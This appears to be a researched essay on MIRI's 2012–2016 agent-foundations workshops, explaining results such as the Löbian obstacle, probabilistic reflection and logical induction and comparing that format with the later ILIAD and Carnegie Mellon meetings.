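Demski's account is also favourable, but qualified. After a decade in which he often saw research partnerships drift apart, he felt that he and his colleagues had arrived at a shared space. He warned that his colleagues might not feel the same way and that he could not see clearly where they were converging. An ILIAD co-founder replied that the founders had suspected from the start that research directions had more in common than people assumed. Another reader had noticed the same thing and listed several pieces of mathematics that kept reappearing in different projects, but could not say what they meant as a whole.

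These people are not typical participants. Demski gave a talk and wrote papers for two ILIAD conferences, Wentworth ran sessions, and Gietelink Oldenziel was an organiser. The person who praised the 2023 meeting in a comment on *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* was also excited about going again. People like these have more to gain from a conference than a newcomer who knows nobody. No account has surfaced from a first-time participant or from anyone who was disappointed.

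## MIRI's research workshops, 2012 to 2016

MIRI held its first research workshop in Berkeley from 11 to 18 November 2012. Of the four participants, only Eliezer Yudkowsky worked for MIRI. Paul Christiano was at UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász were at Google. They worked all week on how a formal system could reason consistently about its own beliefs. The second workshop ran for three weeks in April 2013. MIRI planned for eight more people to join the original four for the first nine days, and for the four to then continue alone for another 13.

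### Size, length and selection

The main workshops up to November 2016, taken from MIRI's *Research Workshops*, were:

| Dates | Participants | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | 4 | Reasoning about one's own beliefs |
| 3–24 April 2013 | 12, then 4 | The same, plus cooperation between programs and self-modifying systems |
| 8–14 July 2013 | 8 | Self-modifying systems, probabilities for mathematical statements |
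| 7–13 September 2013 | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 (Oxford) | 11 | Reflective agents, probabilistic logic |
| 14–20 December 2013 | 13 | Self-modifying systems, probabilistic logic |
| 3–11 May 2014 | 9 | Various |
| May–August 2015 (six workshops) | 9–11 each | Introductions to three topics on MIRI's research agenda |
| 12–14 August 2016 | 9 | Decision theory |
| 11–13 November 2016 | 13 | Various |

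MIRI ran seven other workshops between April and October 2016, on type theory, machine learning and other approaches to AI safety. Workshops usually lasted a week in 2013, but every workshop in the table from 2015 onwards lasted three days.

In October 2013, Yudkowsky told several critics that the workshops were his way of finding people who could do the research themselves, whom he wanted to bring together. He did not expect other AI projects to make their systems safe by adding MIRI's results at the end. The discussion appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). His colleague Luke Muehlhauser said that MIRI's staff approached technical people who might want to attend, and he thought that technical problems attracted brilliant people and academics more easily than strategic questions did. Jacob Steinhardt, who had attended the April workshop, was not sure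 that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

The first six workshops involved 35 different people, and Yudkowsky was the only MIRI employee among them. MIRI then began to invite people back. Everyone at the May 2014 and August 2016 workshops had attended before, as had most of the 13 participants in November 2016, six of whom worked for MIRI. The six workshops in 2015 were for newcomers. The same four MIRI researchers attended each one, with five to seven guests. They discussed open problems in one topic, and the guests began projects that later appeared as short posts on MIRI's forum.

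### The Löbian obstacle

Much of this work concerned AI systems that rewrite themselves or build successors. Suppose a machine takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule, also using T. The successor would take only actions that T proves safe, so the machine could approve it by showing that any action T proves safe really is safe.

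Löb's theorem rules this step out, even though anyone who relies on T already assumes that its proofs are correct. The theorem is that, for any formal system T that includes basic arithmetic and any sentence φ, if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T also proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable in T, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. If L is provable, then T can also prove that L is provable, and together these give a proof of φ. By the theorem's assumption, φ follows. This shows that if L is provable, then φ, and that statement is equivalent to L. T can carry out this argument, so L is provable, and therefore φ is too.

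If the machine could prove that every provably safe action is safe, it could prove that if flooding the city is provably safe, then flooding the city is safe. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that flooding the city is safe. The same goes for every other action, so its proofs would no longer distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. A machine with reliable proofs therefore cannot prove this general statement about its own system. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle.

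The machine can still trust a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀'s proofs are correct, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. But Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that each generation then has weaker mathematics than the one before. In this example, the approvals stop after ten generations.

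The machine can also check actions one at a time. The obstacle matters only if the machine cannot foresee which actions its successor will consider, which is likely if the successor is more capable.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal system with basic arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, someone could write a sentence that was true exactly when it was false. Christiano came to the first workshop with the idea that such a system might still be able to assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities.

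Let P(φ) be the probability that the system assigns to the sentence φ. The principle that the group settled on is that, for any rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

The inner P is a symbol in the system's own language, and φ in quotation marks is a name for the sentence φ. If the system gives a conjecture a probability of 0.8, it is certain that this probability is between 0.79 and 0.81, and between 0.7999 and 0.8001. But the principle does not make it certain that the probability is exactly 0.8.

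This small amount of doubt avoids the paradox. Yudkowsky's example is a sentence, W, that is true if the system gives W a probability below 0.3, and false otherwise. If the system gave W a probability of 0.2, the principle would make it certain that the probability was below 0.3. It would then be certain of W, so the probability would have to be 1. If it gave W a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that W was false, so the probability would have to be 0. The only consistent value is 0.3. The system is then certain that its probability for W is extremely close to 0.3, and it sees a 30 per cent chance that the probability is slightly lower.

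The group still had to show that one assignment could satisfy the principle for every sentence at once, which they did with a fixed-point argument. For any assignment P, they considered all the assignments Q that describe P correctly, meaning that Q is certain of every statement of the form a < P('φ') < b that is true of P. P is usually not one of them, but if it is, it describes itself correctly and the principle holds.

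A graph shows how this works for W alone. Let x be the probability that P gives W, and let y be the probability that Q gives W:

- If x is below 0.3, Q is certain of this, so y is 1.
- If x is above 0.3, Q is certain that W is false, so y is 0.
- If x is exactly 0.3, Q may be unsure which side of 0.3 it is on, so y can be anything from 0 to 1.

The graph runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.3 and continues along the bottom. The diagonal line y = x has to cross it somewhere, and does so at 0.3. If Q also had to be certain that x was exactly 0.3, y could only be 0 at that point. The vertical part would disappear, and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

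To handle all sentences together, the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies when each point is matched with a set of points. Here, each assignment P is matched with the set of its correct descriptions. The possible assignments must form a closed and bounded (compact) space, and a mixture of any two must also be a possible assignment. Every P must have at least one correct description, and any mixture of two correct descriptions must also be correct. If a series of assignments approaches P and their descriptions approach Q, then Q must describe P correctly. The strict inequalities guarantee this last condition, because if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do all probabilities close enough to it.

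According to Yudkowsky, the four spent most of the week proving that one version after another of Christiano's idea would fail. A version that looked as if it might work emerged the day after the workshop was scheduled to end. They released a draft paper four months later, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented it as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. A LessWrong reader soon noticed that the main theorem was trivial as printed. A misprint had changed which sentences the theorem covered, but the proof established the stronger result.

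### What the theorem left open

Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle remained. The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute it. No one had worked through how a machine could use it to approve a successor.

Part of the difficulty is that the principle is stated from outside the system, so the system may obey it without believing that it does. A machine seems to need that belief to trust a successor built like itself. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, presents an impossibility result for one natural way of adding the belief. The system can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the basic rules of probability and logic. But it must assign zero probability to the claim that they are coherent and also obey a version of the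 principle stated in the system's own language.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post also found that the principle allows bad decisions. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or a gamble that pays $10 unless a sentence G is true. One reader constructed a G with a probability of only 0.1, so the gamble is worth $9 on average. A probability assignment can obey the principle and still lead the agent to take the $5. The agent is certain that it will not gamble, and the principle barely limits what it believes would happen if it did. It can therefore believe that G would probably be true if it gambled, so it takes the $5 and never finds out that it was wrong.

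### The workshops of July and December 2013

The July workshop produced a negative result about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Mathematicians gain confidence in a conjecture as they check more cases. A program could similarly give each statement a probability and keep revising it forever so that it converges, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that this approach can fail.

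Some statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, claim that every number passes a test a computer can carry out. Making the probability of every true statement of this kind approach 1 seems reasonable, but it makes the probability of some true statements of a more complicated kind approach 0. Statements of the more complicated kind claim that for every number there is another with some property, as in the conjecture that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two.

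A short argument shows why. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "for every n, there is a step after the nth at which the program gives G a probability below 1/n". Suppose G is false. Then for some n, the program's probability for G stays at or above 1/n at every step after the nth. A computer could test this claim one step at a time, so the claim's probability approaches 1. But the claim implies that G is false, so the probability of G must approach 0, which contradicts the claim. G must therefore be true, so its probability approaches 0 by definition.

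MIRI (2014) released the report on this result in December 2014, 17 months after the workshop. To avoid delays like this, participants in the December 2013 workshop wrote up their results quickly and roughly during the week and in the days after it, while they were still excited about them (Fallenstein, 2013, *Results from MIRI's December workshop*).

They wrote seven short reports, three by Benja Fallenstein and one each by Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Jeremy Hahn and Nisan Stiennon. MIRI says that several results built on the July and November workshops and on research between them. Nik Weaver, who had written a response to an earlier paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, came for a day to give a tutorial on it.

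Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* shows why researchers could not get around the Löbian obstacle by simply letting a machine assume that its successors' proofs are correct. Suppose a machine has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, no matter when. On the first day, it considers leaving the button alone and handing over to an identical successor, which will either press the button or prove that one of its own successors will. If the machine may assume that such proofs are correct, it can conclude that the button will get pressed in either case, so it does nothing. Every later machine reasons the same way, so nobody presses the button even though each machine has proved that somebody will. A good solution would let a machine trust its successors enough to improve itself, but not enough to put off its goals for ever.

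The other main theme in December was how to learn from patterns in mathematics. Fallenstein gives the example of a property that, as far as anyone can tell, holds for exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰. Somebody then picks one of these numbers with a formula so complicated that nobody can work out whether the property holds for it. A sensible reasoner would presumably assign a probability of 0.9 that it does. Demski's proposal, the best at the time for assigning such probabilities, did not do this.

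### Later work with roots in the workshops

MIRI credits the April 2013 workshop with the paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which improved on earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. This looks circular, and one might expect neither to find a proof.

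Löb's theorem shows that the two programs cooperate. Let φ be the statement "both programs cooperate". If φ is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. The programs' formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove φ, and both cooperate. This is the same theorem that stops a machine from trusting its successor. Neither program is easy to exploit, because each cooperates only with an opponent that provably cooperates in return.

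The April group also improved parametric polymorphism, Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle, and one of the December reports examined a version of it. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had attended the Oxford workshop, built a related method into HOL, a computer system for checking mathematical proofs. Their method assumes that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. If a proof is correct given n of these sets, a system that assumes n + 1 of them can trust it. A designer can start with any n, so the chain of trust can be as long as they like, but it still gets shorter with every generation. This is the clearest case of an idea passing from one workshop to another and then into a published paper, although Fallenstein had the idea before either workshop.

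The best-known later result is *Logical Induction* (2016), which is about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Four of its five authors first attended a workshop while working or studying elsewhere, and later joined MIRI. Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor came in April 2013, Soares in December 2013 and Scott Garrabrant in May 2015. The fifth, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, first appears in MIRI's lists in August 2016, weeks before the paper came out. He may have attended an earlier event for which MIRI listed only institutions, since MIRI described everyone at the August meeting as a veteran.

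The paper originated more recently than these dates suggest. According to Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, it came from attempts to combine two papers that MIRI researchers had written that year. One paper gave a method that respects logical relationships, such as that the probabilities of two statements that cannot both be true add up to at most 1. The other gave a method that learns from patterns. Given many digits of π, it should treat 3 and 5 as equally likely values for a distant digit. The researchers were surprised that the two methods did not seem to fit together, and they found a much more general theory while trying to reconcile them.

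Fallenstein described the same problem, learning from patterns, in December 2013. The workshops helped MIRI find most of the authors, and participants had worked on an early form of the problem, but there is no evidence that the solution came from a workshop. Some of the authors might have joined MIRI anyway, since they were already interested enough to attend.

### Whether MIRI oversold the result

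Steinhardt, then a graduate student, criticised MIRI's work in a LessWrong discussion in late 2013. He found Christiano's probabilistic result interesting but thought MIRI had oversold it. He doubted that the Löbian obstacle would affect real systems, because people predict their own behaviour fairly well without overcoming it, and programmers regularly prove facts about particular programs even though no method can do this for every program. He was unimpressed by the results on cooperating programs. In his view, MIRI had invented that kind of decision theory and nobody else studied it, so new results about it were bound to be easy to prove.

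Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of the result. He thought his work was plausibly, but not obviously, a significant contribution. But he also thought Steinhardt had missed part of the point, which was that people can reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality, and that no formal theory yet captured this kind of reasoning.

MIRI's announcement of the first workshop partly supports the charge. In it, MIRI presented the new framework as a working basis for a set theory in which any property defines a set, an assumption that leads to paradox in ordinary set theory. Weeks later, Yudkowsky wrote that the set theory was at a very early stage and could easily fail. He and MIRI were more careful about the Löbian obstacle, which neither claimed to have overcome.

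In a longer reply to Steinhardt, Fallenstein argued that program analysis works by examining what a particular program does, step by step, but a machine's millionth successor may use designs that no person or early machine could understand. Whoever builds the first machine therefore has to rely on a general argument that each generation will reason correctly about the next, the kind of argument that Löb's theorem blocks.

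Fallenstein also thought that ordinary human reasoning was too unreliable for a system that modifies itself a billion times. If each change has a one in a billion chance of ruining the system's goals, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the risk from each change must be below about one in 100 billion. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach that level of confidence except formal proof.

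The two eventually agreed on roughly where they differed. Steinhardt thought some way of reasoning closer to human thought than to formal logic could probably avoid Löb's theorem and still be safe enough. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely. Steinhardt wanted a concrete example of an AI system that would run into the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only simplified models, because nobody knew how to build a real system of that kind. This made the research hard to refute but gave Steinhardt little reason to accept it.

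Fallenstein conceded that the July participants had run into avoidable trouble because they did not know Haim Gaifman's earlier work on uncertainty in logic well enough.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy organised a more formal assessment in 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. One was an early account of logical induction that existed only as a presentation. The other four were papers whose authors had all attended at least one workshop. Two of four technical advisers reviewed each paper, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. Open Philanthropy staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda.

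The reviewers were not all outsiders. Christiano and Steinhardt were two of the four technical advisers, and Dewey had attended two workshops while at Oxford. Open Philanthropy asked for recent papers partly because Christiano might have worked on older ones, so the reviewers did not assess his result on probabilistic reflection. Their reviews are better evidence about the people and the agenda than about any particular workshop.

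The HOL paper got the best reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like it. As far as the reviewer knew, the paper's system was the first general-purpose one to allow a chain of trust of any chosen length. Fallenstein and Kumar built the system for programs that update themselves, but had not tried it on one.

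Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers questioned whether the problem was real, because they expected advanced AI to use rules of thumb or probabilities rather than proofs. One added that a long but limited chain of trust would probably be good enough. Soares agreed that practical systems would not be based on logic, but he thought a rule of thumb that approximates a method that does not work would probably not work well either. He used logic because it was the best available tool for making precise statements about what a program will do. He thought a limited chain of trust would treat only the symptom, and he wanted to understand why the best theories of reasoning break down when they refer to themselves.

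Reviewers were less positive about the paper on logical relationships. One external reviewer guessed that any such method would be extremely slow, and pointed out that users could not tell how close its current probabilities were to their final values. Another asked for a natural example in which the method did better than earlier ones. Soares accepted that the lack of examples was a weakness. He did not mind the slowness, because earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not run on a computer at all.

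The reviewers were more critical of the paper about learning from patterns. It concerns a predictor that waits longer and longer to learn whether it was right. If the delay grows exponentially, the predictor may have seen only 13 results after a million predictions, so no method can reliably keep up with the best available forecaster. The paper's main theorem therefore depends on strong assumptions. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. This reviewer also said the paper's proof did not establish the theorem.

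Before the reviews, Soares wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called this paper incorrect. He later admitted that the proof was a bit lax, and Taylor published clarifications. His other predictions were more accurate. He gave a 60 per cent chance that external reviewers would be lukewarm about the paper on logical relationships, and 57 per cent for the one on patterns. He also agreed that neither was compelling on its own, because their value lay in the conflict between them.

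Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, comparing its total output to one to three years of work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. They also thought, with less confidence, that the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research they might fund. The technical advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since driven most progress in AI, so this objection matters more now than it did in 2016.

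MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it was making progress. If so, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence against the research, but it is also hard to see how an outsider could have tested MIRI's claims. Before the reviews, Yudkowsky wrote that the most useful ideas in AI safety would look so simple that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would feel that anyone could have had them. He may be right, but trivial results would also look simple to such a reviewer.

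Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for one year and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for giving anything included doubts about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem, and the hope that MIRI would bring more technical people into the field. MIRI (2016) called the grant the largest it had ever received. The following year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recommended another $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. That money was for MIRI as a whole, so the increase does not show that Open Philanthropy had come to value the work that began in the workshops.

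## How the newer meetings differ from MIRI's workshops

MIRI ran at least nine research workshops in 2016, but it lists only three for 2017 and a final one for 2018. The 2017 workshops lasted two days each. One was for technical people who had not worked much with MIRI. At another, participants looked for connections between agent foundations and Paul Christiano's research. The 2018 workshop, held over a weekend in July, had 13 participants, mostly research interns from MIRI and UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

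### From proving theorems to recruiting programmers

The change came after MIRI began a new line of research in 2017 that involved building software. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding an unusual kind of mathematician, but could now use good engineers from many backgrounds. MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a functional programming language.

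MIRI looked for these engineers at AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of four-day workshops. The staff came mostly from MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes days of talks, classes, discussions and walks in a former bed-and-breakfast on the California coast. MIRI covered all expenses, including flights from anywhere in the world, and drew participants largely from groups such as functional programmers.

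MIRI ran eight of these workshops in 2018. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), one participant from that year joined full time, four took internships and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Arthur says in *AIRCS Workshop* that MIRI decided against hiring him half a week after he attended one. Someone involved in the decision confirmed in a reply that the workshop had made the difference. MIRI also used its 2013 workshops to find staff, but participants in those spent the week on open mathematical problems.

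Some of that older style survived in a summer programme for fellows, which lasted two and a half weeks in 2018. More than 170 people applied for its 30 places, up from 50 applicants for 20 places a year earlier. The participants finished by writing up new analyses on the spot, much as people had in December 2013. MIRI thought the programme was better than its predecessors at starting lasting collaborations.

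The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic, and MIRI had no plans for more as of 2023.

### Closed research and the end of the team

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. Soares worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He said researchers held back from ideas they might not be able to share, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He also thought early scientific work often came from people working in isolation, who did not have to keep translating their ideas for others. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from visitors and fewer chances to find out which collaborations worked.

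In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy would at least provide evidence about what happens when a laboratory takes this step. The evidence so far is discouraging but hard to interpret. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the non-public project he was most excited about had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the cause was the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject, so the failure is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy.

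Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI during this period, did blame secrecy for slowing research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he said that secret work lacks the feedback that public work gets, and that he had never been sure what would happen if MIRI discovered something good. His view contradicts the reports from closed retreats, but both could be right if privacy helps people produce ideas and also makes the bad ones harder to notice.

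In 2020 MIRI considered becoming a home for many different approaches to alignment, with some exchange between them, which is close to what ILIAD's organisers attempted four years later. MIRI did not pursue this, and by 2023 its leaders thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. They saw more hope in an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI put public communication and policy first, though it still supported some technical research.

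At the end of June 2024 the Agent Foundations team, which included Demski and Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI to work independently. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered keeping the team as a separately funded group. An employee commenting on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025) still thought the team had been an excellent use of money at the time.

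The first ILIAD opened two months after the team left. Its organisers had announced it in early June, and the Agent Foundations series had begun in 2023, so it was not a response to the closure. But it gave a place to meet to people who had just lost their employer.

### The people and problems that carried over

Two of the 11 speakers announced for the first ILIAD, Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, appear on MIRI's workshop lists. The overlap was larger at ODYSSEY. Garrabrant, Andrew Critch and Jacob Hilton were on the organisers' lists for that conference, and Demski and Sam Eisenstat wrote papers for it. All five had been to MIRI workshops.

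Several people involved in the newer meetings and related publications attended MIRI's introductory workshops in 2015. Garrabrant and Eisenstat attended the same one in early May, and Kosoy and Hilton attended another later that month. Demski and Jess Riedel, now an editor of the Proceedings of ILIAD, both attended one in June. Victoria Krakovna, who is on the advisory board of the *Alignment* journal, attended one two weeks before that. Each workshop lasted three days and led to only a forum post or two, which gave little sign of these later connections. Most of the six workshops' 40 guests, however, do not appear in the records of the newer meetings.

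Demski's main problem is also an old one. He wants to know when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties that matter for safety, or more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. Four people worked on a narrower form of this question in November 2012. When a reader asked whether he meant accurate copying, Demski said the difficulty was for an agent to trust something at least as intelligent as itself, whose behaviour it cannot predict in detail. He has also extended the problem to when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

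Work on programs that cooperate by reading each other's code also continued after the April 2013 workshop where participants developed it. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a 2019 paper by Critch, who had attended that workshop. The paper generalises Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources, which include all real programs.

Other ideas at the newer meetings also came from MIRI but have no known link to its workshops. In 2020 MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Kosoy and Alex Appel, as its most interesting public work of the year. Demski used Cartesian frames in his ODYSSEY paper. Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's version of imprecise probability, which she discussed in Sydney.

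The Carnegie Mellon conferences are closest to MIRI's old agenda. The topics of *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* include reflective stability (whether an agent would choose to stay as it is) and updateless decision theory. The 2026 topics include logical induction, which MIRI developed to answer a question from its early workshops. ILIAD covers these subjects too, but most of its announced speakers came from research programmes that MIRI's workshops never covered.

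### The formats compared

| | MIRI research workshops, 2012–2016 | ILIAD | Carnegie Mellon conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually 4–13 | About 120 in 2024 | 30–40 planned |
| Length | Usually a week in 2013, three days from 2015 | Five days, as advertised | Five days |
| Who chose the problems | MIRI | Track leaders and participants in 2024, mostly participants since | Organisers listed topics, participants proposed talks |
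| Selection | MIRI approached people and invited many back | Some speakers confirmed in advance, open applications for others | Open applications |
| Range of theory | Mostly logic, probability and decision theory | Several research programmes | Mostly agent foundations |
| Who wrote up results | Participants, often with MIRI staff | Authors, with outside reviewers | Authors; no proceedings known |
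| Delay to publication | Days to 17 months | About eight months for the first issue | Unknown |
| Jobs with the host | Research posts at MIRI | Three-month fellowships by 2026 | The same fellowships, since Iliad runs both series |

The Carnegie Mellon meeting resembles MIRI's workshops in subject and comes closer to them in size, but with 35 people it is still nearly three times as big as the December 2013 workshop. Its organisers also do not give participants a problem and a week to solve it, so in that respect it is more like an academic conference than a workshop.

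The last row of the table may show the most important difference. MIRI could offer a promising participant a salary to keep working on the same problem. Most people at ILIAD or Carnegie Mellon depend on their existing job or a separate grant to support any further work.

### Papers per participant-day

Dividing the time people spent at each meeting by the number of papers it produced gives a crude comparison. At MIRI's December 2013 workshop, 13 people met for seven days and wrote seven reports, which is 13 participant-days per report. At the first ILIAD, about 120 people met for five days and the Proceedings published nine papers, which is about 67 participant-days per paper. By this measure, MIRI's workshop was five times as productive, or seven times if all seven days in ILIAD's published dates are counted.

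The figure depends heavily on which MIRI workshop one picks:

| Meeting | Participant-days | Write-ups | Participant-days per write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, November 2012 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| MIRI, April 2013 (as planned) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| MIRI, July 2013 | 56 | 1 | 56 |
| MIRI, December 2013 | 91 | 7 | 13 |
| ILIAD, 2024 | 600 | 9 | 67 |

The table includes only the main direct write-up from each of the first three workshops. The April 2013 workshop looks worse than ILIAD, although it led to the paper on cooperating programs, one of the best-known results from any of these workshops. The December workshop looks good partly because participants finished work from earlier meetings. Adding the July workshop and the November workshop in Oxford gives 224 participant-days for eight write-ups, or 28 per write-up.

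The write-ups also differ. The December reports were short, rough and released without review. Reviewers read the ILIAD papers, and the editors may have rejected most submissions. If reviewers had accepted only a third of the December reports, MIRI's figure would rise from 13 to 39.

A bigger problem is that some ILIAD authors may have finished most of their research before the conference, in which case their time in Berkeley had little to do with their papers. Most of the other participants were not trying to write a paper that week. If each of the nine papers had two authors who attended, counting only those 18 people gives 90 participant-days, or ten per paper, which is fewer than in December 2013. The ratio can therefore favour either format, depending on whose time one counts.

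### Whether small groups are better at proving theorems

One explanation for MIRI's theorems is that a small group working on a single problem is well suited to finding proofs. The best example is the first workshop, where four people rejected one version of Christiano's idea after another until they found one that seemed to work. They could do this because everyone knew the current definitions and why the last attempt had failed. Keeping everyone informed is easier in a group of four, which has six pairs of people, than in a group of 120, which has 7,140.

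MIRI's staff had a similar impression in 2020, when MIRI wrote that small research retreats seemed to lead to an unusual number of productive conversations. It suspected that novelty and a fixed end date explained only part of this. During the pandemic, researchers who lived together in quiet rural areas felt that they tried more decisive experiments and changed course faster. Their biggest change was to stop focusing on the research they had started in 2017, which may have been a good decision but was not a mathematical result.

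MIRI's later history also suggests that a small, focused group is not enough. From 2017 its researchers had privacy, money and years to work together, and by their own account the main project failed. Logical induction, the most celebrated result from MIRI's research, originated outside the workshops. In a public question session held by MIRI (2016), a colleague of Garrabrant's said that Garrabrant came up with it on his walk to work.

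A small group may help most when someone brings a promising idea for others to attack, as Christiano did in 2012. Demski's ODYSSEY paper began similarly, with a talk and then a discussion with Garrabrant at a meeting of 30 to 40 people at Carnegie Mellon. ILIAD could offer the same conditions by setting aside rooms and whole days for groups of four or five.

### Whether large meetings are better for finding collaborators

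A large, mixed meeting has more potential collaborators, but participants still have to find them. Suppose that one stranger in 50 would make a good research partner. The chance that there is at least one among the 119 other people at ILIAD is about 91 per cent. But someone who has long conversations with four new people a day, chosen at random, meets 20 of them in five days and has only a 33 per cent chance of finding a partner. At a workshop of 13 strangers, everyone can meet all 12 others, for a chance of 22 per cent.

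The larger meeting is still better in this example, but by much less than you might expect from its size. Tracks, introductions and published lists of interests could help people choose whom to talk to. At a mixed programme, people can also meet others who would never have been invited to the same small workshop, which matters if the best partner works in a different field.

So far there is no evidence of this advantage, and no known joint paper by people who first met at ILIAD. MIRI's small workshops, by contrast, were a good way to find colleagues. MIRI hired six researchers in 2014 and 2015, all of whom had first attended a workshop: Benja Fallenstein, Soares, Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant. Demski and Mihály Bárász, who had also attended, had agreed to join by October 2016.

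MIRI brought new people to one workshop after another, so the example of those eight people doesn't show that large meetings are unhelpful. The first six workshops had 35 participants in total, about as many as a Carnegie Mellon conference. A series of small meetings can reach many people while letting each group work closely together, but it takes longer, and the host has to choose each group well.

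The 2018 summer fellowship combined some of these strengths. Thirty people spent two and a half weeks together, long enough to get to know one another and write something. MIRI was pleased with the analyses and the collaborations, although it was judging its own programme.

### What else changed

MIRI hired some of its workshop participants, and the work they did as employees makes the workshops look more productive in the long run than a week of meetings could be on its own. Garrabrant, for example, developed logical induction while working at MIRI. A workshop may have helped MIRI find him, and his salary then gave him time to think. A fairer comparison with ILIAD would follow only the workshop participants whom MIRI did not hire.

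The problems were also newer in 2013. Researchers had only recently stated many of them precisely, and some of the first results may have been easier to find. Garrabrant later compared MIRI's public progress in 2018 with his predictions for five areas of research. Progress fell short in three, including decision theory and self-trust, and matched his prediction in the other two. The shortfalls may mean that the problems were getting harder, but MIRI had also kept more of its work private than he expected, and it warned that the scores did not measure its overall progress. Today's theorists face harder questions but also have better tools, including logical induction and Cartesian frames.

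Deep learning changed both the subject and who studies it. In 2013 MIRI's researchers reasoned about idealised machines because nobody had a general AI system to examine. At ILIAD, specialists in singular learning theory and computational mechanics can test their mathematics on trained networks, so their conversations can lead to experiments as easily as proofs. Because of the same progress in AI, MIRI's leaders concluded that theory would probably arrive too late, and they stopped funding the team most likely to hold workshops like those of 2013. No meeting in either of the newer series has tried MIRI's original format, in which a few people worked on one problem for a whole week.
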